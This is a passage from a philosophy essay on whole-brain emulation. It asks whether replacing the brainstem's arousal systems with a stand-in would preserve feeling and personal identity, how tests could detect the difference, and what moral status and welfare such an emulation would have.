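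A ventilator also works very differently from the breathing centre it replaces, yet the patient's mind loses nothing. Block's objection therefore counts against a stand-in only if the nuclei carry out some of the mind's processing themselves, and on the enabling view they do not.

### A loss that nobody could report

An emulation with a perfect local stand-in either feels everything it would have felt with a full brainstem, or has lost some feeling and can't tell anyone. In the second case, it wouldn't know about the loss either. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose brain is gradually replaced by silicon, and who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient couldn't form a new belief or wish without some change in his brain's processing, and there has been none. The emulated cortex's processing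 is also unchanged, so if the fear were missing, the emulation would still sincerely believe that it was afraid.

Defenders of the enabling view can say that nothing is lost because, on their view, the nuclei matter only for the signals they send to the forebrain, and the stand-in sends the same signals. They may add that it is strange to believe in a feeling whose absence would change no belief, word or action. But that argument would also apply to a spreadsheet that replaced the visual cortex and then, one region at a time, to one that replaced the whole brain. Pelczar accepts that such a being would have ordinary human experiences. Anyone who disagrees needs a separate reason to think that the inner workings of the cortex matter and those of the brainstem don't. The best reason is probably the evidence that damage to particular parts of the cortex removes particular contents of experience.

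Some defenders of the constituent view can accept that feeling might be lost without anyone noticing. Panksepp and Merker already think that an animal or child without a cortex can have feelings it can't describe. If so, it would not be very surprising if a cortex without a brainstem could describe feelings it didn't have. Pelczar offers a helpful comparison, though he applies it to beliefs rather than experiences. A car's temperature gauge is normally reliable, but it gives false readings if the thermometer comes loose from the engine. Similarly, a report of fear may be good evidence of fear only when the signals come from a real brainstem.

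Chalmers thinks that only people with impaired thinking, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, could be so wrong about their own experience. According to Mogensen, Block answers that someone whose introspection fails this badly does have an impairment. Block says that Chalmers begs the question by assuming that an impairment must involve a change in functional organisation. With a stand-in, the critic doesn't have to dispute that assumption, because the organisation of the brainstem has changed.

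Other defenders of the constituent view can say that the feeling consists in a function, so it survives if the stand-in performs that function too. Solms could say this of a stand-in that ranked the emulation's needs. He could then agree with defenders of the enabling view that the emulation is afraid, but hold that the fear is partly in the stand-in. His answer would depend on how the stand-in produces its signals, since a device could send the right ones without ranking any needs.

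### Playing back old signals

A recording is the simplest device of that kind. A computer can repeat a run exactly, so the builder of an emulation could compare a recording with a responsive stand-in under identical conditions. Suppose the builder runs a full emulation through an afternoon in which a door slams at three o'clock, and saves every signal the nuclei send. The builder then deletes the nuclei, restarts the rest of the emulation from the same state with the same sights and sounds, and plays back the saved signals. The cortex goes through the same states as before, and just after three the emulation says it was frightened.

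A perfect local stand-in would have sent the same signals as the recording. But if the door had stayed open, only the recording would have sent a burst at three o'clock. Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to the recording, even when the signals match, because his definition of organisation includes how each part would respond to different inputs, and the recording doesn't respond to anything in the emulation.

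Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, consider a more extreme version, in which investigators record the spikes of every neuron in someone's brain during an experience, then play them back into the same neurons. The tissue and the spikes are the same both times, but during playback the equipment makes each neuron fire regardless of what the other neurons are doing. The question is whether the person would have the experience again. *Does neural computation feel like something?* simulates the experiment with a very simple artificial subject that has a light sensor connected to a model of the visual system. The subject's original task is to press a button when it detects a green light, and the recording runs from the light to the press. The simulation can't show whether the experience would return, but it shows which parts of the process playback preserves.

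Playing back only the brainstem's signals is a much smaller change, because the neurons of the cortex still affect one another normally. Someone who thinks experience depends on interactions within the cortex could accept that the emulation is frightened but deny that Gidon and colleagues' subject would experience anything.

Responsiveness might matter because it affects what the signal is about. If today's temperatures happened to match yesterday's, a film of yesterday's thermometer readings would show the same figures as a working thermometer, but only the thermometer would be measuring today's temperature. If a feeling is partly a way of registering one's own condition, as Solms and Damasio think, then the recording is like the film. It carries information about the needs and dangers of the earlier run, which happen to match the present ones.

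There is a serious argument on the other side. Suppose the builder adds a responsive stand-in that checks the recording and would take over if the afternoon went differently. The afternoon goes exactly as before, so the stand-in never takes over. The arrangement would now respond correctly to any change, but apart from the checking, everything that happens is the same as with the recording alone. It is hard to believe that a backup that never takes over could make the difference between fear and no fear. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a similar problem in 1989 for theories on which running the right computation is enough for experience.

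A possible answer is to look at what causes the signal. With a responsive stand-in, the slam activates the emulation's auditory system, which causes the burst of noradrenaline. With a recording, the burst comes from a slam in an earlier run, even if there is an idle backup. Block makes a related distinction between his conversation machine and a two-way radio. The person at the other end of the radio hears the questions before answering, while the programmers who wrote the machine's answers never do. Similarly, a living brainstem connected to an emulated cortex by radio would react to the emulation's present situation, while a recording only passes on an earlier reaction.

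In ordinary use, the two signals would not match for long. If a visitor said something nobody had said in the first run, the emulation would react to it, and the recorded bursts would soon come at the wrong times.

### Can anything else do what a neuron does?

The argument so far assumes that the stand-in is perfect. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) gives reasons to doubt that other materials could easily do everything that neurons do. Many materials could be used to build a device that receives pulses and either fires or doesn't. But neurons also respond to diffusing substances such as nitric oxide, exchange signals with glia (the brain's other main type of cell), and change their own future responses as they work. Cao argues that the brain's metabolism and information processing are so closely connected that performing one function well restricts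 how a part can perform the others. The more of these functions a replacement has to perform, the fewer materials are suitable.

This is a particular problem for the arousal systems, because some of their chemicals act on more than neurons.

As Pelczar explains, Block's objection is that biology contributes something to consciousness besides the functions it performs, while Cao's is that nothing else can perform those functions. Cao's argument is therefore compatible with Chalmers's principle. A silicon brain with the same organisation as a human brain might have the same experiences, but such a brain might be impossible to make.

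Chalmers can reply that his principle is only about systems with the same organisation, so it isn't refuted if silicon systems can't have that organisation. That is correct but doesn't help a builder who needs a working replacement. His more practical reply is that a copy needn't be exact, because neurons are noisy and respond a little differently to the same input on different occasions. If a replacement's response falls within that normal variation, it does as well as the neuron itself could reliably do.

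Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, answers that small differences accumulate, because neurons keep changing as a result of their own activity. For example, suppose that bursts from a real nucleus come 100 milliseconds after a sound on average, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. A stand-in whose bursts come after 104 milliseconds on average would seldom be outside the normal range. But over 100 sounds, the average for the real nucleus would typically be within about

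10 / √100 = 1 millisecond

of 100, so a steady error of 4 milliseconds would be conspicuous. Synapses that strengthen or weaken depending on timing might gradually settle at different strengths. A functionalist can reply that the stand-in should also match the average, the spread and the way they change with experience. This would solve the problem, but each added requirement makes the stand-in more complicated and probably more like the nucleus that it was supposed to simplify.

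In an emulation, Cao's argument is a bigger problem for the modelled cortex than for the stand-in. Godfrey-Smith quotes Block's remark that it may be difficult or impossible to simulate the slow spread of transmitters in real time in a small space, as a chip inside someone's head would have to. These limits on time and space don't apply to a stand-in on a computer, which only has to send signals that the modelled cortex can use. If the modelled cortex leaves out glia and nitric oxide, even a full emulation of the brainstem could not act on them.

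Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on large-scale electrical rhythms combined with signals between individual cells, and he thinks an artificial system would need different hardware from present-day computers to be a good candidate for consciousness. If either he or integrated information theory is right, modelling the brainstem in more detail would not help on an ordinary computer.

If Cao is right, an undetectable loss is also less likely in practice. A real stand-in would probably send slightly wrong signals, which could change what the emulation says or does.

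### What tests could find

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes judging an emulation by how closely it matches the original person on a large set of tests, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. Some of the tests measure the network, including how fast neurons fire, how closely they synchronise, and how complex their response to a stimulus is. Others measure memory, planning, attention, movement and language, or use questionnaires about the person's own experience. Linssen and Koene leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious, and describe even a comprehensive set of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging how faithful it is.

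Such tests could expose a crude stand-in if testers also varied the conditions that normally change arousal. In one memory test, people watch a series of letters and respond when a letter matches the one that came, for example, three places earlier. An emulation with a fixed arousal setting might match the original person's score in a quiet room, but not late at night or just after a fire alarm. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could change someone's personality and desires, so they suggest a first round of tests immediately after the transfer. But that round would miss any slow effects of a stand-in, such as synapses that drift over several months, and in later rounds testers would struggle to separate those effects from any changes caused by losing the body.

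A perfect local stand-in would get the same results as a full emulation on every test of behaviour or of the cortex. Measurements inside the brainstem would differ because the stand-in has no cells there. But the builder already knew that, and the measurements would not show whether a feeling was missing too.

The perturbational complexity index tests the cortex, so it could not distinguish the two either. The pulse it uses could, however, help distinguish a recording from a responsive stand-in. In a full emulation, disturbing the cortex can change the signals that the nuclei send back. A perfect local stand-in would reproduce that change, but a recording would not. The effect on the index might be small, so testers should compare the arousal signals themselves with and without the pulse. This would show whether the signals are responsive, but testers would still need a theory to judge whether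 responsiveness matters for feeling.

The dancing qualia experiment would be fairly easy to run in software if a full emulation existed. A program would switch at random between the modelled brainstem and the stand-in while the emulation attended to its mood and pressed a button whenever its feelings seemed to change. This would be a good test of an imperfect stand-in, because the emulation could not know when to expect a difference. With a perfect one, we would know the result in advance. Chalmers says the same of his own version, since the person is bound to report that nothing changed.

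A report is useful evidence only if it is more likely when a feeling has been lost than when it hasn't, or the reverse. Suppose that a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a stand-in has dulled an emulation's feelings. She estimates that a dulled emulation would complain of feeling flat 60% of the time, and an unaffected one 10% of the time. If it complains, the odds of a loss become

(30 × 0.6) : (70 × 0.1) = 18 : 7

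which is a probability of 72%. With a perfect local stand-in, the emulation is equally likely to complain in either case, so her estimate should stay at 30% however many times she asks.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel have argued that many theories of consciousness face this difficulty. If a theory's predictions about experience depend on inner workings that can change while the reports stay the same, then replacing one system with another could change the prediction but not the reports. Researchers who trust the reports would have to reject the theory, and those who don't would have no obvious way to test it. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a broad class of functionalist theories avoids the problem. A theory on which feeling depends on the brainstem's own cells does not avoid it, because a perfect local stand-in would replace those cells without changing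 the reports. Its defenders would have to rely on evidence from ordinary brains, in which the reports still depend on those cells.

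## Would the emulation be the same person, and how could it be harmed?

Testers may be unable to tell whether replacing the brainstem systems with a perfect substitute has removed some of an emulation's feelings, but people would still have to make decisions about the emulation. Someone considering having her brain emulated would want to know whether she would be the one who woke up. Whoever ran the emulation would need to know what could harm it, and whether it would still matter morally if it had lost its feelings.

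### Memories that can no longer become conscious

In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if she can remember having that person's experiences. For neo-Lockean philosophers, a chain of overlapping psychological connections is enough, and the connections can be beliefs, wishes and character traits as well as memories. On this view, a woman of 70 who has forgotten being ten is still the same person as that girl if she remembers being 40 and, at 40, remembered being ten. This view is encouraging for anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, because a good enough copy of a brain would preserve the connections.

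Meier thinks the arousal system creates a serious problem for the neo-Lockean view. Damage the size of a sugar cube in the upper brainstem can leave someone in a permanent coma, while the hemispheres that store their memories still receive blood and oxygen. He cites a 62-year-old woman with a severe head injury, in whom investigators found that only the fibre tracts of the arousal system were completely cut. Such a patient's memories and beliefs remain in her brain, so a neo-Lockean has to say that she still exists, even if she will never have another experience. Meier finds this untenable for a theory that is supposed to define people by their psychology.

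A neo-Lockean might object that permanently unconscious memories are not mental states at all. Meier answers that someone in dreamless sleep has only unconscious memories and beliefs, and neo-Lockeans rely on these to explain how she survives the night. He argues that it can't matter whether she later wakes up. He imagines two brothers, Hypnos and Thanatos, who go to bed at midnight. Thanatos dies of a heart attack before he falls asleep, while Hypnos sleeps without dreaming until his heart fails at dawn. Neither is conscious after midnight, but Hypnos surely existed until dawn.

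Meier also considers the objections that losing the arousal system changes the mental states themselves and that surgeons might one day replace the system. He then suggests adding a condition to the neo-Lockean view, namely that a person survives only if the mental states that connect her to her past remain accessible to consciousness.

A saved copy of an emulated cortex, with no arousal signal, is in some ways like Meier's patient. But its builder could supply a signal at any time, so its memories would remain accessible, unlike the patient's. The emulation would therefore meet the extra condition if the same person woke up. Meier doubts that even a human patient would wake up as the same person.

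### Would someone else wake up?

Meier raises two separate problems with replacing a patient's arousal system. Engineers might never build a working device, and if they did, the person who woke up might not be the original patient. He does not claim to solve either problem. But he suggests that a particular person's consciousness may depend on the arousal network that developed along with her cortex, and he takes the system's complexity as a hint of this.

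The complexity of the brainstem's arousal systems is a good reason to doubt that engineers can replace them, but it gives little reason to think that a successful replacement would create a different person. The immune system is also extremely complex, and patients remain the same people after a bone marrow transplant replaces most of it. A stronger argument is that the cortex and brainstem develop together, so a substitute might never fit a cortex that had adjusted to the original. But a poor fit would probably leave the patient confused or unresponsive rather than create a new person with the old one's memories.

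McMahan, who compares the arousal system to a switch, would expect the same person to wake up. In his view, a mind survives as long as enough of the cerebral hemispheres can still produce consciousness with suitable support. He doesn't require any particular memories to survive. Suppose a man with early Alzheimer's disease learns that he will suffer a painful injury without anaesthetic after he has lost nearly all his memories. McMahan thinks it would be rational for the man to fear the pain, which suggests McMahan believes the man himself would feel it.

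On the same view, an emulation would be someone new, whether its builder modelled every neuron in the brainstem or used four numbers instead. McMahan says that if surgeons replaced destroyed hemispheres with perfect duplicates, the result would be a new mind, and an emulated cortex is at best a duplicate.

McMahan allows that the brainstem may be more than a support system. He thinks it most likely that the brainstem subtly affects the "emotional hue" of some experiences, which would not make it essential to the mind's survival. But if some mental states are located in the brainstem, replacing it would remove part of the mind. Whether the same mind survived would then depend on how much of it had been in the brainstem, and there might be no definite answer. If Panksepp was right that basic emotions arise below the cortex, this possibility is much more serious than McMahan assumed.

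Someone could run the same emulation twice, once with a fixed setting and once with a responsive global signal. The two copies would be different people, so they couldn't both be the original person. McMahan follows Derek Parfit in arguing that when one person divides into two, neither is the original, but the original has as much reason to care about each of them as about her own future. The relation that justifies her concern can also be stronger or weaker. A neo-Lockean could therefore ask how closely each copy continues her psychology, rather than which copy is the original. A cruder substitute for the brainstem systems would probably weaken that connection.

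### When a machine takes over the last function

In *An Alternative to Brain Death* (2006), McMahan describes a patient whose machines already perform all but one of the critical functions by which his brain regulates his body. Just as the brain is about to lose the last function, another machine takes it over and performs it in exactly the same way. Nothing else about the body changes, and McMahan finds it very hard to believe that this replacement could be the difference between life and death.

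The case is about whether the body is still a living organism. McMahan argues against people who think an organism dies when its brain does. He treats consciousness separately because he thinks people are embodied minds, not organisms, and cease to exist when the brain areas that produce consciousness irreversibly stop working. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that no machine could reproduce awareness.

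The argument works for the body because an organism is alive if its organs work together, and the machine keeps them working together. A similar argument about the arousal nuclei would have to assume that consciousness depends only on forebrain activity. That assumption is the enabling view itself, so the 2006 case can't be evidence for it.

The comparison also depends on McMahan's machine doing exactly what the brain did. A perfect local stand-in would do this for the signals that reach the cortex, but a fixed setting would not, so accepting the comparison gives no reason to think that a fixed setting is harmless.

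### A different temperament

The psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed that extraverts have lower cortical arousal than introverts and seek more stimulation to compensate. If he was right, setting an emulation's arousal slightly too high could make a sociable person find parties exhausting. Meier discusses Eysenck's theory because it suggests that losing the arousal system would change some of a patient's mental states, but he replies that the theory is controversial and in any case concerns only personality traits. A belief, such as that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, persists when a person is drowsy.

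Meier's reply is good enough for a patient in a coma, whose traits don't affect what she does. But an emulation would be awake, and its traits would affect its life. If it stopped going out, it would make fewer friends and form different plans. After ten years, it might have many memories and wishes that the original person would never have had.

People change in similar ways without ceasing to exist. Some Parkinson's patients began to gamble compulsively when they took dopamine agonists. Their families may well have felt that they were not themselves, but nobody concluded that the patients had died and been replaced. An operator could also raise an emulation's arousal on Monday and restore it on Tuesday. It is more natural to describe this as one person whose temperament changed for a day. If temperament determined identity, the emulation would instead cease to exist on Monday and come back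 on Tuesday, with memories of the day in between. The change would still matter, because the emulation would be less faithful to the original and might object to having been altered.

### Thought without feeling

An emulation with a replaced brainstem might be able to see, think and plan, but nothing would feel good or bad to it. This could happen if, for example, the periaqueductal gray generates affect and the builder left it out. Philosophers disagree about whether a being without affect would have moral status, that is, whether it would matter for its own sake in moral decisions.

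In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers calls such beings philosophical Vulcans, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. They are conscious and may want to advance science or help their families, but they feel no pleasure at success or disappointment at failure. Chalmers says he would certainly not choose to become one. But he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel, and about as bad as killing an ordinary human.

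Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people whose joys and sorrows are extremely faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why removing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range probably matter less than others, which he considers obviously false.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a similar one applies to consciousness. A being with the faintest conscious thought differs only slightly from one with none, yet Chalmers tentatively holds that moral status requires consciousness. Anyone who sets a threshold for moral status must accept either that a small difference can matter a great deal or that moral status comes in degrees.

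Smithies argues in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status* that only beings capable of affect have welfare, meaning that things can be good or bad for them, and that only beings with welfare have moral status. He thinks Chalmers's intuition about killing Vulcans has another explanation, since it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to shorten a journey, although a rainforest has no welfare. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would still be about as bad if its death affected nobody else.

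Smithies also gives a more systematic argument that begins with an imaginary sea creature called the Blob. It can perceive and think, but it can't move and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. He concludes that nothing could be good or bad for the Blob, because something can be good for a being only if that being has desires.

Smithies then argues that having a desire takes more than a tendency to act in ways that bring something about. A zombie (a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences) could have that tendency, and Smithies thinks that zombies have no welfare. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and gets no pleasure from doing it. According to Smithies, this tendency gives the man no reason to turn on radios, because it involves no feeling about whether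 they are on. Vulcans lack such feelings about everything, so by his argument they have no desires and no welfare.

Chalmers answers that a Vulcan scientist is not much like the man with the radios, because she judges that science is important and acts on that judgement. He also points out that neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it and argue that each can occur without the other. He thinks Vulcans matter and zombies probably don't because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. He admits that this is speculative, and Smithies is right to press him on it. Accepting that Vulcans matter may even weaken the case for requiring consciousness, as *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2023) argues.

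Luke Roelofs defended a middle position in 2023, arguing that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it by giving it reasons to act. Pleasure and pain do this, but a conscious judgement that something is worth doing may do it too. This view could grant moral status to Vulcans but not to the Blob. Chalmers finds it much more plausible than the view that only affect counts, but he worries that it would also exclude a being that had rich conscious thoughts about mathematics but no motivation to do anything.

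An emulation without affect would be more like the Vulcan scientist than the man who turns on radios, because it would inherit the original person's reasons. If the original person loved her brother, the emulation might remember why, still judge that his happiness was important, and call him every Sunday. Chalmers, and probably Roelofs, would consider that enough for moral status. Smithies would have to say that the calls could be good for the brother but not for the emulation.

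Even Smithies might grant the emulation moral status, because he requires only the capacity for affect. If connecting a better stand-in would allow an emulated cortex to feel again, the emulation arguably has that capacity in principle, just as McMahan's comatose patients still have the capacity for consciousness. But if feelings occur in the missing brainstem, restoring it would give the emulation a new capacity.

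### Control over another mind

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, imagines an undetectable implant that lets someone else change a person's moods, intelligence and personality by remote control. The operator of an emulation with simplified neuromodulatory signals would need no implant, because they could change its mood by editing a number. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, on which a person is vulnerable to someone else if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from them, and can't stop them from withholding it at will. An emulation would depend on its operator in this way for a suitable arousal signal.

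Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An emulation would be less vulnerable if it could choose among several independent operators, or if rules limited what each operator could do. He therefore thinks institutions matter more than the good intentions of any one operator, and he prefers competing institutions to a single central authority. A responsive stand-in signal could also help a little, because it would depend on the emulation's own state instead of a value chosen by the operator, although the operator could still rewrite the program.

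An operator could harm an emulation without meaning to, for example by fixing its noradrenaline at a high level to make it attentive. From the moment it started running, the emulation might be as anxious as an animal with an overactive locus coeruleus, and it might be unable to calm down because the level would never fall.

Speed could make such a mistake much worse. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, emulations could eventually run a million times faster than human brains. Even at 1,000 times normal speed, an emulation left unattended for eight hours overnight would experience 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, before anyone saw that it had complained.

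The emulation could at least complain, because the wrong signal would reach its cortex and affect what it said. But the operator might attribute its fear to the shock of becoming an emulation, or agree with Solms that a preset value produces no feeling. If LeDoux and Brown are right instead, the emulation could feel months of dread, and the operator couldn't tell from its complaints, which would be the same either way.

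An operator might also have a reason to prevent an emulation from sleeping, since one that never slept would have 50% more time to work than a person who sleeps eight hours a day. Keeping its cortex in a waking state might be as easy as leaving Goldman and colleagues' adaptation parameter at zero.

Whether the emulation would suffer depends on what else its builder modelled. In people, the pressure to sleep rises during the day and falls at night. If the builder included this build-up but a fixed setting prevented sleep, the emulation might become more and more exhausted without being able to doze off. If the builder left out both the build-up and sleep, it might never feel tired, but it could still lose the benefits that sleep has for memory. Sleep also gives people a break from distress, so an emulation that never slept and was miserable whenever awake would be miserable for 24 hours a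 day instead of 16.

In other cases, an operator might reduce distress without dealing with its cause. Suppose an emulation is lonely because its operator has cut it off from its family. It keeps asking to speak to them, so he adjusts its settings until it stops asking. According to hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings make a life better or worse, he has improved its life.

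Chalmers and Smithies both think that welfare can depend on more than experience, and refer to Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they like. For instance, two people with the same experiences can differ in welfare if both believe they have friends but only one does. By that standard, the calmer emulation is still worse off for having lost its family. If distress signals an unmet need, as Damasio and Solms think, the operator has removed the signal without meeting the need. This also makes the emulation's reports less useful, because its calm no longer shows that nothing is wrong.

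Reducing distress can still be the right thing to do. An emulation might feel hungry although it had no body to feed, so the hunger itself would be the only problem. A life with very little distress doesn't have to be empty, either. Chalmers describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel physical pain and has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of positive experiences. So before reducing an emulation's distress, an operator should ask whether they could remove its cause instead, and whether the emulation agrees to the change.

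### Precaution

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, quoted by Ars Technica, that emulated animals "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Under this principle, it is wrong to pinch an emulated rat's tail for no reason if it is wrong to do that to a laboratory rat. Sandberg's example of countervailing evidence is electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's.

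The principle is harder to apply to an emulation with a simplified arousal system, because it could correspond to an intact animal or to one with a damaged brainstem. Electrical activity may not help much in choosing between them, since even Goldman and colleagues' 68-region model produces waking patterns. Merker would count a missing midbrain as evidence that the emulation felt nothing, while LeDoux and Brown would not. Assuming that an emulation without a brainstem couldn't suffer would therefore mean relying on one side of an unresolved dispute.

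Sandberg also suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers. These could work better than real ones, because the builder could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he also mentions leaving out whole pain systems. Blocking signals from a virtual body seems fairly safe, but removing parts of the brain might not be. An emulation without a periaqueductal gray, for example, might feel more pain, since damage to that region can cause chronic pain. Painkillers would also do little for an emulation with constant anxiety.

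Choosing the settings could itself cause suffering. A builder who tried ten levels for each of four neuromodulators, in every combination, would need 10⁴ = 10,000 runs. With a detailed human emulation, each run might be part of someone's life. Suppose that each run lasts an hour from the emulation's point of view, that a tenth of the settings would be distressing to a being that could feel, and that there is a 5% chance that this emulation can feel. The expected amount of distress is

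10,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 50 hours

The builder would cause 1,000 hours of distress if emulations of this design can feel and none if they can't, so the 50 hours is only an expected value. A low probability that they can feel is therefore not much reassurance when the number of runs is large.

Some of those runs could also leave an emulation in a bad condition. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He warns that this could leave people responsible for a large number of emulated "patients". If a bad setting was the only problem, correcting it might cure them, but it would not undo their past experiences or the changes in their synapses.

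Chomanski describes responses to these risks ranging from Thomas Metzinger's proposal to ban research on artificial consciousness to John Basl's more modest safeguards. A builder who went ahead could reduce the risk by first fitting the stand-in to recordings, keeping early runs short and slow enough to monitor, and giving the emulation a way to pause itself.

The builder might also try to prevent suffering by removing all affect. If Smithies is right, nothing that happened to the emulation afterwards could be bad for it, provided the change removed even the capacity for affect. But if Chalmers is right, the emulation could still have full moral status, and the builder would have taken away its capacity for joy as well as suffering.
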